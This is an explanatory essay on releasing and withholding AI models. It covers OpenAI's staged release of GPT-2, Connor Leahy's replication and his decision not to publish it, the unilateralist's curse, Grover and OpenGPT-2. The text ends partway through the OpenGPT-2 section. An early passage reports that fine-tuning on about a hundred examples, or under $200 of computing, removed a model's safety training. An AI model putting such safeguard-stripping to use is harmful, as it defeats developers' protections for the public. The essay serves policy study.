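# How one actor can end everyone's restraint: the GPT-2 replication of 2019 and the LLaMA leak of 2023

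## Model weights, withholding, and the problem of the single releaser

Developers of artificial intelligence sometimes withhold all or part of a finished model. Often the reason is commercial, but sometimes they fear what strangers would do with it. If several people or organisations could each publish the same model, or a close match, restraint of this second kind lasts only as long as all of them hold back.

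Two episodes appear to show one actor ending everyone's restraint. In 2019 OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later made ChatGPT, held back the largest version of its text generator GPT-2, and two recent graduates trained a copy and published it. In 2023 Meta, the company that owns Facebook, gave its LLaMA models only to researchers it had approved, and within a week one recipient's copy was on the open internet. The episodes are less alike than they seem, because the graduates built their own model and owed OpenAI nothing, whereas the leaked LLaMA copy was Meta's own file.

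### What a model consists of

A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. It calculates how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, adds one, and repeats the process with the longer text. This process can produce letters, answers to questions and working computer code. Programmers don't write the rules behind the predictions. The program is a network of simple calculating units, and each connection between two units has a strength, expressed as a number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as running a huge number of examples through the network and adjusting those strengths whenever it makes mistakes. The resulting numbers are the model's weights.

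Training a model produces a file of numbers, called parameters. Anyone who has the file can run and alter the model without the developer. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size, and the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI held back has 1.5 billion.

Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while copying one takes a disk and a connection. Changing a finished model is also cheap. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset to change a model's behaviour, can remove the refusals that a developer trained in. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several experiments of this sort. In one, a team undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter model with under $200 of computing. Another team needed roughly a hundred training examples.

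Publishing weights is therefore irreversible. The US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, noted in a 2024 report on open models that a developer who publishes weights can no longer rescind access or moderate what people do. Deleting a copy from a website deters many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can pass it on by other means, such as BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. The developer also cannot fix flaws in copies on other people's machines. Large models are somewhat easier to control, because a model too big for a personal computer usually has to run in a commercial data centre, whose operator can be served with a legal demand.

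### Ways of sharing and withholding

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts five years of releases along a six-step scale from total secrecy to total openness. Four arrangements on or near that scale matter most here.

| Arrangement | What outsiders get | What the maker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The model in growing sizes, over months | Watch for misuse and stop before the next size |
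| Gated access | The weights, after approval and under a licence | Refuse applicants; little once a file has gone out |
| API access | Answers from the model on the maker's servers | Monitor use, limit it, cut people off, withdraw the model |
| Open weights | The weights, for anyone to download | Rely on the licence, if there is one |

An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, though people often call it that. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with restrictive licences and without their training code.

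Access through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model, is the only arrangement in the table that keeps the weights with the developer. Customers can still copy some of the model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers and training another model to imitate them. This technique is called distillation, and some researchers have used as few as 1,000 examples to fine-tune highly capable models this way.

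Gated access is less secure than its name suggests. Each approved recipient holds the same file as the maker, and only the recipient's promise not to share it keeps it from the public. Solaiman judged gating "unreliable as a technical mechanism" for downloadable models, because researchers share things within their circles and the maker cannot see them do it, though she still considered it a barrier. The NTIA similarly found that licences restricting redistribution can be hard to enforce.

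### Replication and leak

A model that its maker has withheld can reach the public in two quite different ways.

Replication means training a new model from published descriptions to match one that its maker withheld. It takes a description of the method, a similar body of text, computing power, money and skill. Solaiman counts the technical paper, the training code and the configuration settings among the ingredients, so a laboratory that publishes its paper but keeps its weights has disclosed its method while withholding the result of expensive training. Anyone with the means can try to replicate the model without breaking a promise, because they never made one. The new model has different weights and may be better or worse than the original, so somebody has to measure whether it matches.

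A leak happens when someone passes on the original weights without permission. Anyone with access to the file can leak an exact copy with no skill and almost no money. An employee or approved recipient who does so breaks a contract or licence, while an intruder has stolen the weights. In 2022, the British company Stability AI opened its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to users on its own servers. The weights leaked 12 days later, before the company had published them.

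A maker can also know more about possible leakers than about possible replicators. A company that gates its weights chooses who gets access, and each approval adds a known person to the list of possible leakers, but it has no such list of people who could replicate the model. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on GPT-2, OpenAI admitted that it had largely failed to find out how far other people's replication efforts had got.

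### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the standard explanation of why one of many actors will probably release eventually, even if all of them are careful and well-meaning. In one of its hypothetical cases, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Most of them think publication is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, after which the others can no longer keep it secret.

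In their model, each of n actors can release the thing without the others. Release has a true value for the common good, V*, which is the same whoever does it and which nobody knows. Each actor's estimate equals V* plus a random error, and the errors are independent. Each actor releases if their own estimate is above zero.

Suppose V* is negative, so that release is a mistake. The chance p that a given actor makes it is 1 − F(−V*), where F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. For the thing to stay unreleased, all n actors have to get it right, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. So:

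P(at least one releases) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the true value of release is −1, and the actors' errors in estimating it are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A single actor releases wrongly only if their error exceeds +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor releases is 58% with five actors and 82% with ten, and it approaches 100% as the number of actors grows.

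Nobody in this story is selfish or reckless, and their errors are not biased in either direction. The average of the ten estimates would probably be near −1. But the group acts on its highest estimate, and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates the painting's value wins it.

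The opposite problem arises when an action needs everyone's consent. Any one actor can then block it, as a permanent member can in the UN Security Council, so the most pessimistic actor decides and too little gets done.

### What the authors would have people do

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which an actor in this position should give the others' judgement enough weight to cancel the group's tendency to act too often. They describe several ways to comply.

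The actors can pool their evidence and talk. If that fails, or they cannot find each other, each can adjust their own estimate by asking what the initiative would be worth if theirs were the most favourable estimate. In the paper's example, true values vary around zero, also with standard deviation 1. The best rule for two actors is to release only when one's own estimate exceeds 0.54, and for four actors the threshold is 1. Four actors who follow this rule wrongly release something worth −1 about 9% of the time, compared with half the time for four naive actors. They still release something worth +1 94% of the time.

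Actors can also keep their own opinions but defer in what they do, by following existing institutions or holding a vote. With five actors and an action whose true value is −1, a majority vote wrongly approves the action 3% of the time, whereas without a vote at least one actor wrongly goes ahead 58% of the time. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference the following February. Where no vote is possible, "The Unilateralist's Curse" suggests imagining one, and acting only if a majority of those able to act would approve.

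The people who could release a model can vote on whether to do so only if they know who the others are. The maker of a gated model has a list of everyone given access. If other laboratories could replicate the model, no one has a complete list, so the best anyone can do is imagine the vote, and the result is only as good as their guess about what unknown people in those laboratories think.

### Objections

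The formula assumes naive actors. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, considers actors who take each other's reasoning into account. An actor's choice matters only if nobody else releases, so a rational actor should reason as though everyone else has declined. But if everyone reasons that way and stays silent, silence carries no information, and the actor is back to trusting their own judgement. The post's solution is for actors to randomise. With 15 actors whose private impressions are right 75% of the time, each one who favours publishing should do so with a probability of about 15%. By the post's formulas, the group then publishes a harmful paper about 43% of the time, compared with 99% for naive actors and 2% for a majority vote. Rational actors therefore do better than naive ones but still err often, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that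 people reason this way in practice.

The assumption that actors err independently is a more serious weakness for AI releases. People deciding whether to publish a language model have mostly read the same papers and arguments, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation among five actors' errors is 0.5, the chance of a wrongful release falls from 58% to about 41%. If they all make the same error, it is 16%, the same as for one person. Correlation also matters when people hold back, since ten people who do so because they trust the same expert amount to one opinion, as a commenter pointed out under *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another post from the same forum. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) acknowledged in an endnote to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working-paper version, that real actors will have overlapping information and different starting beliefs, and that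 a model with those features would be far more complex.

The unilateralist's curse concerns actors who want the same thing but disagree about the facts, and it explains much less when their goals differ. A company may withhold a model because it plans to sell access, and a student may publish one to build a reputation. If so, the company's restraint is poor evidence that release would do harm, and the student's decision is poor evidence that the student honestly overestimated the value of releasing the model.

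Finally, restraint can be the mistake. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the US government's secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same clearance presumably thought leaking would do no good. If he had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet. The "Mostly Good" post adds the examples of Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, and argues that punishment, loyalty and habit already hold dissenters back enough. Bostrom and colleagues accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm over history, but say it may have offset excessive deference, a separate fault that is perhaps weaker now. This implies that more conformity helps only where people do not already conform too much.

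In AI, it is not obvious which way conformity pushed. Solaiman's timeline shows open publication as the prevailing practice until GPT-2, so the laboratory that held back in 2019 departed from custom. Armstrong's rule of thumb in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) is that institutions usually already catch the errors of over-optimistic individuals, as drug trials do, and that the curse matters most for rare catastrophes, under-regulated fields and new technologies. Armstrong put future AI in all three groups but expressly excluded the AI of 2016.

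### What to ask of a particular release

The curse is a claim about how often a group errs, so it doesn't show that any given releaser was wrong. With the same spread of true values as in the paper's threshold example, half of them good and half bad, 25% of releases are mistakes when one naive actor decides alone. When any of five can act, 40% are mistakes, so most releases are still good. But if exactly one of the five favours release and the other four have looked at the question and judged against it, the lone releaser is wrong 89% of the time.

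Restraint is collective only if everyone able to release something holds back, whether by agreement or by separate choice. If four laboratories have a model, consider publishing it and decline, their choices are strong evidence against a fifth laboratory's decision to publish. Their not publishing is no evidence if they never considered the question or could not have built the model.

A replication or leak does not necessarily end the maker's restraint. The maker may keep withholding its own version, and if it does publish soon afterward, it may have already planned to.

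The counterfactual effect of a release is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. In the simple model, nothing is ever released unless the lone actor releases it, but a withheld AI model can usually get out in several other ways. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats these routes (independent development, theft, leaks, distillation, a rival's release) as separate clocks, and the first to go off ends the wait. Adding a route shortens the expected wait for everyone who can use it.

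Release then mostly gives people access sooner than they would otherwise have had it, and how much sooner depends on who they are. In Commey's baseline, which uses illustrative rates rather than measured ones, a well-resourced adversary finds a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and an ordinary defender after about 1.43. After one year, the adversary has a 61% chance of already having a substitute, so publication adds only 39% of what it would add for someone with no other route. For the defender, it adds 50%. After two years, the figures are 15% for the adversary and 25% for the defender. Casual misusers, who would not have looked for a substitute, gain nearly the full amount.

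## OpenAI withholds GPT-2, and a student decides not to release a copy (February to June 2019)

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full model. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI acknowledged that some other researchers could already reproduce the work and publish it. It argued that withholding the model would limit who could do so at first and give the field more time to discuss what such systems might do, but it did not say how much time it hoped to gain.

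### What GPT-2 could do and what OpenAI published

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It chose the pages by following links posted on Reddit, a discussion site, and keeping those that other users had rated well. GPT-2 used the same method as OpenAI's previous model, GPT, but with more than ten times the parameters and training text.

The best-known sample began with two sentences by a human author, about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued in the style of a news report, inventing a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz and using his name consistently throughout. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University who had been an intern at OpenAI in 2017, had worked on dialogue systems, and in late 2016 he had searched their output for a single sentence that made sense in context. In *OpenAI's GPT-2*,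 Lowe (2019) thought that a colleague shown the unicorn story the day before the announcement would not have believed that a machine wrote it.

OpenAI disclosed that it had picked its samples by hand. GPT-2 produced reasonably good text in about half of attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. It did badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water. It scored 70.7% on a common-sense test that involves working out what a pronoun refers to, compared with 63.7% for the best earlier system and more than 92% for people. Its output overlapped less with the training text than new human writing from the same sources did, so it was not merely reciting that text.

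OpenAI published a technical paper, the code for generating text, and the smallest of four versions of the model, with 117 million parameters. It withheld the weights of the other three (345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters), the training data and the training code. In May it released the 345-million version, adopted the name "staged release" for its approach, and began sharing the two largest versions with selected partners in AI and security. It believed that by then many others could train a model as good as the 345-million version.

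### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI said it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, such as misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam. It called withholding the model an experiment, admitted it was unsure the decision was right, and said AI researchers would eventually need publication norms of the kind that biologists and computer-security specialists had long debated.

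Toby Shevlane later interviewed several of the people involved for his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which gives a fuller account of how they reached the decision. Staff had been playing with early versions during 2018, and some urged a senior colleague not to release anything before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, the same colleague sat in an airport generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and found it alarmingly good. When he posted samples to the staff chat, others grew more worried too.

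He also told Shevlane that withholding the model was partly "a symbolic thing". He said progress was fast, and that researchers would not be ready when it mattered, in about five years, unless they started changing their habits while doing so still looked like a joke.

OpenAI was also watching Google, whose researchers had published a post in January 2019 about a related design, Transformer-XL. They listed generating long, realistic articles among its exciting applications. OpenAI's staff concluded that others were about to discuss the same ability, that Google would not do anything unusual about release, and that OpenAI had better frame the subject first. This reasoning fits badly with the idea that withholding would contain the danger, because a laboratory that expects its rivals to publish can't expect to keep the ability scarce for long, though it can influence how people first hear of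 it.

### Publicity and open research

Many researchers thought OpenAI was only seeking publicity. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, was among those who called the announcement a fear-mongering publicity stunt. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance on condition that they wait until an agreed hour to publish. The Next Web considered this ordinary practice, but it led to a burst of stories on one day about an AI too dangerous to release. One of the headlines that followed was "Brace for the robot apocalypse." The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, objected that a few journalists got to use the full model while academics did not.

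Lowe accepted that outsiders could not rule out this motive. OpenAI was a non-profit at the time, and attention probably brought in donations. He trusted the staff because he knew many of them, but that is little reassurance to people who don't. But he argued that the question they had raised deserved an answer even if they had raised it out of greed, because AI researchers would eventually build something that people could badly misuse.

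Shevlane's explanation holds whether or not anyone was sincere. To justify withholding a model, a laboratory has to say that the model can do something new, and researchers who compete for credit hear that as a boast. One joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had improved on the previous record in a Wikipedia test by 0.8 points, so now it was dangerous. University researchers already resented how well industrial laboratories marketed their papers, so they were primed to distrust OpenAI's argument. Still, the staff conceded part of the charge when they talked of symbolism, because they did want attention, at least for the change in custom they hoped to start.

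Critics also complained that withholding the weights hindered research, because outsiders could not fully check OpenAI's results or study the risks it described. Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, argued in its article *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that AI had advanced quickly because researchers could build directly on each other's code and models, and that others might copy OpenAI's secrecy. EFF shared this fear, noting that private laboratories already had commercial reasons to publish less and that the expectation of openness was one of the few pressures on them to publish.

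EFF also criticized OpenAI for describing its decision as "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the term means telling the software's maker about a flaw, waiting for a repair, and then publishing. EFF pointed out that GPT-2 had no such maker to repair anything and that OpenAI had given no date for publication. Zhang suggested that OpenAI should commit to a specific date if it really thought a delay was necessary. The May update partly addressed these criticisms, since partners now had the large models and OpenAI planned to release bigger versions in turn, but it still gave no date.

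By the end of May, other groups with similar models were holding back too. Hugging Face, a company committed to open-source AI, had trained its own and announced that it would release nothing bigger until OpenAI did. One person there told Shevlane that releasing a bigger model seemed unfair to OpenAI, whose work Hugging Face had borrowed from, and that they expected OpenAI to release its model soon anyway. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model specialised in fake news articles. Its lead author, Rowan Zellers, thought OpenAI was wrong to withhold large models, because defenders who could not study them would be unprepared when an adversary built one. He still did not post the largest version of Grover online, partly to avoid annoying people. Instead, he sent it to researchers who emailed him, after screening them mostly by looking up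 their names on Google.

There was some collective restraint by then, but neither group seems to have held back because it shared OpenAI's fears. Hugging Face was being courteous and expected a short wait, and Zellers was avoiding a quarrel with colleagues, and reasons like these can disappear quickly.

### Was the danger real?

EFF criticized OpenAI for publishing a bullet-point list of risks instead of an analysis. In its announcement, OpenAI did not estimate how much cheaper GPT-2 would make a disinformation campaign, or identify who would use the model to run one but could not do so already.

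Zhang went further and argued that withholding was the wrong remedy for this kind of technology. He distinguished destructive technologies such as chemical weapons, which work whether or not the victim knows about them, from deceptive ones, which lose much of their power once people know what is possible. Stalin's censors could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be faked. By 2019 everyone had heard of Photoshop, and its fakes did little lasting damage. On this view, the best protection against machine-written text is for everybody to know about it. Zhang also thought none of OpenAI's samples were good enough for direct misuse. One of GPT-2's creators later pointed out that he had linked to the wrong set of raw samples, and he added a correction. The right ones were much closer in quality to the hand-picked stories.

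This is in some tension with the complaint about publicity. If public awareness is the defence, then the lurid headlines of February helped by raising awareness, and OpenAI got them without releasing the model.

*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, disputed the widespread assumption that access to AI is good in itself and was sceptical of the comparison with Photoshop. Lowe's post appears to give the strongest reason for that scepticism, which is that people are swayed by how many others seem to hold a view, even one that makes little sense. Governments already hire thousands of people to post comments for this reason. A machine would let groups without that money do the same and let governments do much more of it. Knowing that such machines exist does not help a reader identify which of two hundred comments came from one, and short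 texts contain little evidence for a detector to use. However, Lowe was defending caution about a generator of unlimited, human-quality text, and he said it was hard to tell whether GPT-2 was good enough to deserve that caution.

Five years later, Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team in 2019, likened the decision to withhold GPT-2 to trading on financial markets, where a person can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

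### Howard's case for release

Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches and researches machine learning, had helped develop the techniques behind models like GPT-2 and had been warning about their misuse. The day after the announcement, he noticed that nobody had properly argued for releasing the model, so he tried to do it himself. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) first worked out what a copy would cost.

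OpenAI's previous model had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors, the chips used to train most AI models. GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so Howard assumed it would need eighty processors for a month. A rented server with eight processors cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost roughly $50,000. Trial and error might double that. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and a machine to hold them for around $20,000.

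Anyone trying to copy the model would probably need at least a couple of months, and Howard welcomed the pause. He did not want AI researchers to treat as normal the equivalent of a zero-day, which in computer security is an attack that exploits a flaw before anyone has had time to prepare. But the price would also keep the model from small organisations without stopping the people he feared most, because a foreign government that wants to swing an election can spend $100,000. The people defending against such a government would need the same tools to recognise its output and push back, and many of them could not pay.

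Howard did not end up endorsing release. He wrote that publishing would make the misuse happen sooner, that withholding would leave fewer defences and less understanding, and that he did not know which was worse. OpenAI's partnerships in May partly addressed his worry about defenders, although they reached selected institutions and he had been thinking of a broad public.

His $100,000 price, however, assumed that people would have to pay for the computing. He mentioned in passing that Google gave it free to research organisations, and Google's donations turned out to matter more than the price.

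### A student trains a copy

Connor Leahy, who later worked at the open-model group EleutherAI, was a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich and had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. He assumed that OpenAI was hoarding the model out of corporate greed, and the secrecy attracted him. "It was much cooler to do something scary, you know?" he told Shevlane. He suspected that the same mystique put off established researchers, who had reputations to protect.

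Leahy (2019), in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, estimated that he spent about 200 hours on the project, most of them in April and May, and 600 to 800 euros of his own money. He had never used this type of model before, or the chips he trained it on. OpenAI's published code gave him the model's structure, which he thought was 80% of what he needed. He still had to collect the text and write the code to read it and train the model.

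Leahy got his computing free from the TensorFlow Research Cloud, a Google programme that lends researchers the company's own AI chips, called TPUs. He did not tell Google about his project at first. The chips he received had too little memory, and he had more or less given up when the programme's staff emailed to ask how he was finding them. He told them that he was trying to make GPT-2 and would need a whole cluster of linked chips, and they gave him one. By his estimate the computing was worth about $43,000. According to Shevlane, Google probably had a commercial reason to provide it, because code for very large models has to suit particular chips, and work done on TPUs would draw other people to them.

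On 6 June 2019 Leahy announced that he had replicated the 1.5-billion-parameter model and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He had already put his code online, along with two smaller models, one of them slightly larger than anything OpenAI had released by then. He published a much longer essay, *GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker*, with the technical post. In it he defended the release, arguing in part that it could push people to face the problem of misinformation online, and asked readers to show him where he was wrong.

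### Two conversations

The essay spread well beyond AI researchers, and Leahy heard from cryptocurrency enthusiasts and a Spanish pregnancy website. Perhaps most of the people who wrote to him wanted him to publish the model.

Leahy had emailed OpenAI as he posted, and by the next day he had spoken for about an hour by video with Clark and two of GPT-2's creators, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu. Clark went into more detail about misuse than OpenAI had in public, including Russian disinformation on social media during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy learned that OpenAI had debated the decision more than its announcement suggested. He came away liking them and less sure of some of his arguments, but still inclined to publish.

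Then he spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher in Berkeley at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris granted that the direct effects of releasing the model would not be very bad, since making babble easier to produce was a small problem compared with the far more powerful systems he expected later. He worried about the habits researchers would have by the time those systems arrived.

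Leahy was persuaded by roughly the following argument. Somebody will eventually build a model that really is dangerous and will need time to check it. But academic careers and market share go to whoever publishes first, and in 2019 a laboratory that delayed for safety's sake could expect ridicule, so each group cuts its precautions to keep up with the rest. A norm of respecting one another's safety concerns would relieve the pressure, but researchers cannot establish it overnight once the dangerous model exists, so they have to practise on models that may turn out to be harmless. GPT-2 was the first prominent attempt at this. There was a small chance that people would remember the episode as a precedent, and Leahy did not want to be famous for breaking the norm before it had formed.

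He told Shevlane that his view had turned 180 degrees. On 13 June he published *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, announcing that he would not release the model. He still stood by most of what he had written a week earlier about GPT-2 itself.

This was the second reason OpenAI had given publicly for withholding GPT-2, that doing so was an experiment in norms. Leahy had seen the argument in February, but he accepted it only after Shlegeris separated it from the claim that GPT-2 was dangerous, which Leahy had never quite believed.

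Leahy's argument has a gap, though. He wanted a world in which nobody mocks a researcher who says, "I'd like to take my time", but one can respect a laboratory's wish to delay its own model and still publish one's own. The case for holding back also requires that delay does the cautious laboratory no good, or harms it too much, if everyone else publishes in the meantime. That is plausible for commercial rivals racing to market. It is less obvious for a student with no product, except that laboratories might conclude from his case that caution is futile. EFF and Zhang would also have answered that a norm of open publication already existed and that Leahy was helping to weaken it. A rule that asks everyone to honour a safety concern, whether or not it is well founded, also gives a good deal of power to whoever raises one. Leahy knowingly accepted this, writing that people should not suffer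 for their concerns even when the concerns turn out to be wrong.

### The copy that didn't work

With OpenAI's help, Leahy also learned that week that his model was much worse than he had thought. In his *Addendum* (2019), published alongside his decision, he blamed beginner's mistakes in his measurements. He had mixed training text into his test text and taken his published samples from a half-trained version. He had become nervous when he realised what he had, and rushed.

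The usual measure of a language model is perplexity, which is e raised to the power −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of the N words it had to predict. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better. The corrected figures for Leahy's copy can be compared with those OpenAI published in February for the best models before GPT-2.

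| Test | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | Best before GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2) | 18.67 | 39.14 | 43.79 |
| Last words of passages (LAMBADA) | 8.63 | 99 | 109.47 |
| Newspaper text (Penn Treebank) | 36.51 | 46.54 | 202.29 |

Leahy's copy had as many parameters as GPT-2 but did worse on all three tests than earlier models. The comparison is a little unfair, because some of those models had trained on the same kind of text they were tested on. But Leahy thought his model was less dangerous as a text generator than even the 117-million-parameter version that OpenAI had released in February.

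Because OpenAI had not released its training code, Leahy could only guess at some of the ways his training setup differed from OpenAI's. The usual training algorithm needed more memory than his chips had, so he used another. He scraped newer pages with different software and had to guess at some settings. Zellers thought Leahy had used too little text and would have come much closer with another month and more money. Leahy also believed he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix. The details OpenAI held back probably made his model somewhat worse, but they would not have stopped him for long if he had kept going.

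In a comment under his own post, Leahy called his decision mostly symbolic, a signal of good-faith cooperation. He had been tempted to publish the model because he thought it was so weak that it was hardly a safety issue. The one practical reason to withhold it was that somebody could have used the weights as a starting point and reached a strong model with less computing.

### Why he changed his mind

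The reversal started an argument on an online forum popular with people who follow AI safety. One commenter thought Leahy gave way because important people had made him feel valued, as people in his position always do. Another replied that he had spent an hour with friendly people from a famous laboratory without changing his mind, and that a different kind of argument had persuaded him afterward. This commenter added that Leahy had also answered comments that were mostly sneers, which someone only waiting for flattery would not do.

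The first commenter then qualified the claim, saying that respect had not caused Leahy's decision but that he would not have listened without it. If the same arguments had come with insults, the commenter thought, Leahy would probably have published out of spite. Leahy's own account gives this some support, since he had described a depressive, paranoid streak and had expected OpenAI either to ignore him or to attack him. The commenter also suspected that Leahy found restraint more attractive because his model had failed, and refusing on principle was a better ending than an embarrassing release.

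The order of the two calls is weaker evidence than the second commenter supposed. Shevlane reports that Leahy greatly admired MIRI but had come to the first call distrusting OpenAI, so the calls differed both in their arguments and in how much the speaker's opinion meant to him. The discovery that the model was weak also came in the same week. But the change in Leahy's views was specific, which favours the argument as the explanation. He kept his views about GPT-2 and adopted a new one about norms, the point Shlegeris had pressed. Someone who only wanted to please OpenAI could have announced that the company had been right about the danger.

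Whatever the cause, Leahy gave up little by not releasing his model, because it was poor. His decision is therefore weak evidence of what a student with a good model would do. His earlier willingness to be persuaded not to release it is better evidence, since he expressed it while he still believed the copy was as strong as the original.

People on the forum also argued over whether Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately first. One participant thought starting with a public ultimatum was uncooperative, and would have emailed, waited two or three days, and then set a deadline a few days later for going public. Another replied that a private exchange would have failed. OpenAI's staff did not convince Leahy, and Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have got in touch if Leahy had not published his plans. The first participant answered that Leahy could not have known this beforehand, and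 that a person can still publish after a private conversation. By the end the two were close to agreeing on a week's private notice followed by a public statement of reasons.

That seems right, mainly because it takes a week and loses nothing. In a private exchange alone, Leahy would have heard the case against release only from OpenAI, whose model he had copied, and an outsider changed his mind. But the public announcement also had drawbacks. A large audience learned from it that one student had apparently done in two months what OpenAI was trying to delay, and Zellers shared it as evidence that staged release did not work.

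OpenAI could talk to Leahy only because he came forward, and only after he had trained the model. Google's staff already knew what he was building when they gave him the cluster, and they gave him more computing power after his posts appeared.

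## Two graduates publish a copy and OpenAI releases the original (August to November 2019)

On 20 August 2019, ten weeks after Leahy decided not to publish his copy, OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and was now withholding only the full model, which was twice as large. The first finding in its post that day was "Coordination is difficult, but possible." Several organisations had built systems that could train a model of GPT-2's full size, and since February OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published a model that large. OpenAI planned to release the full model "in a few months", unless its research partners found something worrying or somebody misused the 774-million version.

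Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees in computer science at Brown University, published a copy with 1.5 billion parameters. They called it OpenGPT-2, and anyone could download it or try it in a web browser.

### Who was holding back

The coordination consisted mostly of other laboratories following OpenAI's example. Hugging Face and Grover's developers had both adopted a form of staged release. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, HAIM, and noted that it was the same size as the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. AI21 seems to have treated the size of the models already public as its limit. Laboratories that copy a leader's restraint stop when the leader does, and their restraint is poor evidence of what they thought about the danger.

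OpenAI found it hard to arrange anything firmer. Doing so required people to talk candidly about proprietary systems, and OpenAI often did not know whom to approach at another organisation or how two laboratories should discuss unpublished work.

"More than five" means at least six. Suppose that each of six groups had a 10% chance of publishing its copy before OpenAI published the original, and that they decided independently. By the formula for the unilateralist's curse, the chance that at least one would do so is:

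1 − (1 − 0.1)^6 = 47%

With ten groups the chance is 65%, and with twenty it is 88%. With six groups, the chance stays below 10% only if each group is more than 98% likely to hold back.

The 10% is only an illustration, and the groups did not decide entirely independently. Hugging Face, for example, was waiting for OpenAI out of courtesy, so it was unlikely to publish first. But six is a minimum, because it counts only the groups that OpenAI had found and that were willing to talk, and those groups were probably more cautious than the ones that weren't. OpenAI would have needed luck to reach the end of its schedule without somebody publishing first.

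### Grover

Gokaslan and Cohen worked from OpenAI's paper and adapted the code of Grover. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues had built Grover to study what a propagandist could do with a model like GPT-2 (*Defending Against Neural Fake News*, 2019).

Grover has the same design as GPT-2, and its largest version also has 1.5 billion parameters. The team trained it on 120 gigabytes of news articles, with each article's website, date, authors and headline marked off as separate fields. A user can fill in some of the fields, such as a headline about a link between vaccines and autism, and the model writes the rest, including the article. The team asked online workers to rate how trustworthy articles seemed. Articles from known propaganda sites averaged 2.19 out of 3, while the versions Grover wrote from the same headlines and other details averaged 2.42.

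Training the largest version took two weeks on 256 cores of Google's TPU chips and cost about $25,000, at 30 cents per core-hour. Collecting the articles cost another $10,000.

The team published its code and the weights of the smaller models, and sent the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied. In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient in July, Rowan Zellers argued that the danger was limited for now. Grover's articles were not good enough to do much damage, a propagandist would need a lot of human labour to keep them on message, and a serious adversary could afford to train something bigger. He was less comfortable with deciding who got the largest model, because checking every applicant took a long time and his team had made up the rules "in a completely unilateral way". He suggested that paper reviewers might vote on whether to release a model, which is close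 to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend.

Withholding the largest model's weights protected less than it seemed to, because anyone who had the code and could get about $35,000 worth of data and computing could train the model again with two weeks of machine time. Zellers knew this and gave it as a reason not to worry about release. He does not seem to have considered that someone might use the code to copy another laboratory's model.

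### How the graduates made their copy

In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe changing Grover's code so that the model learned from continuous text, as GPT-2 had, instead of news articles divided into fields. They left most of the settings unchanged because Grover had trained on a similar amount of text.

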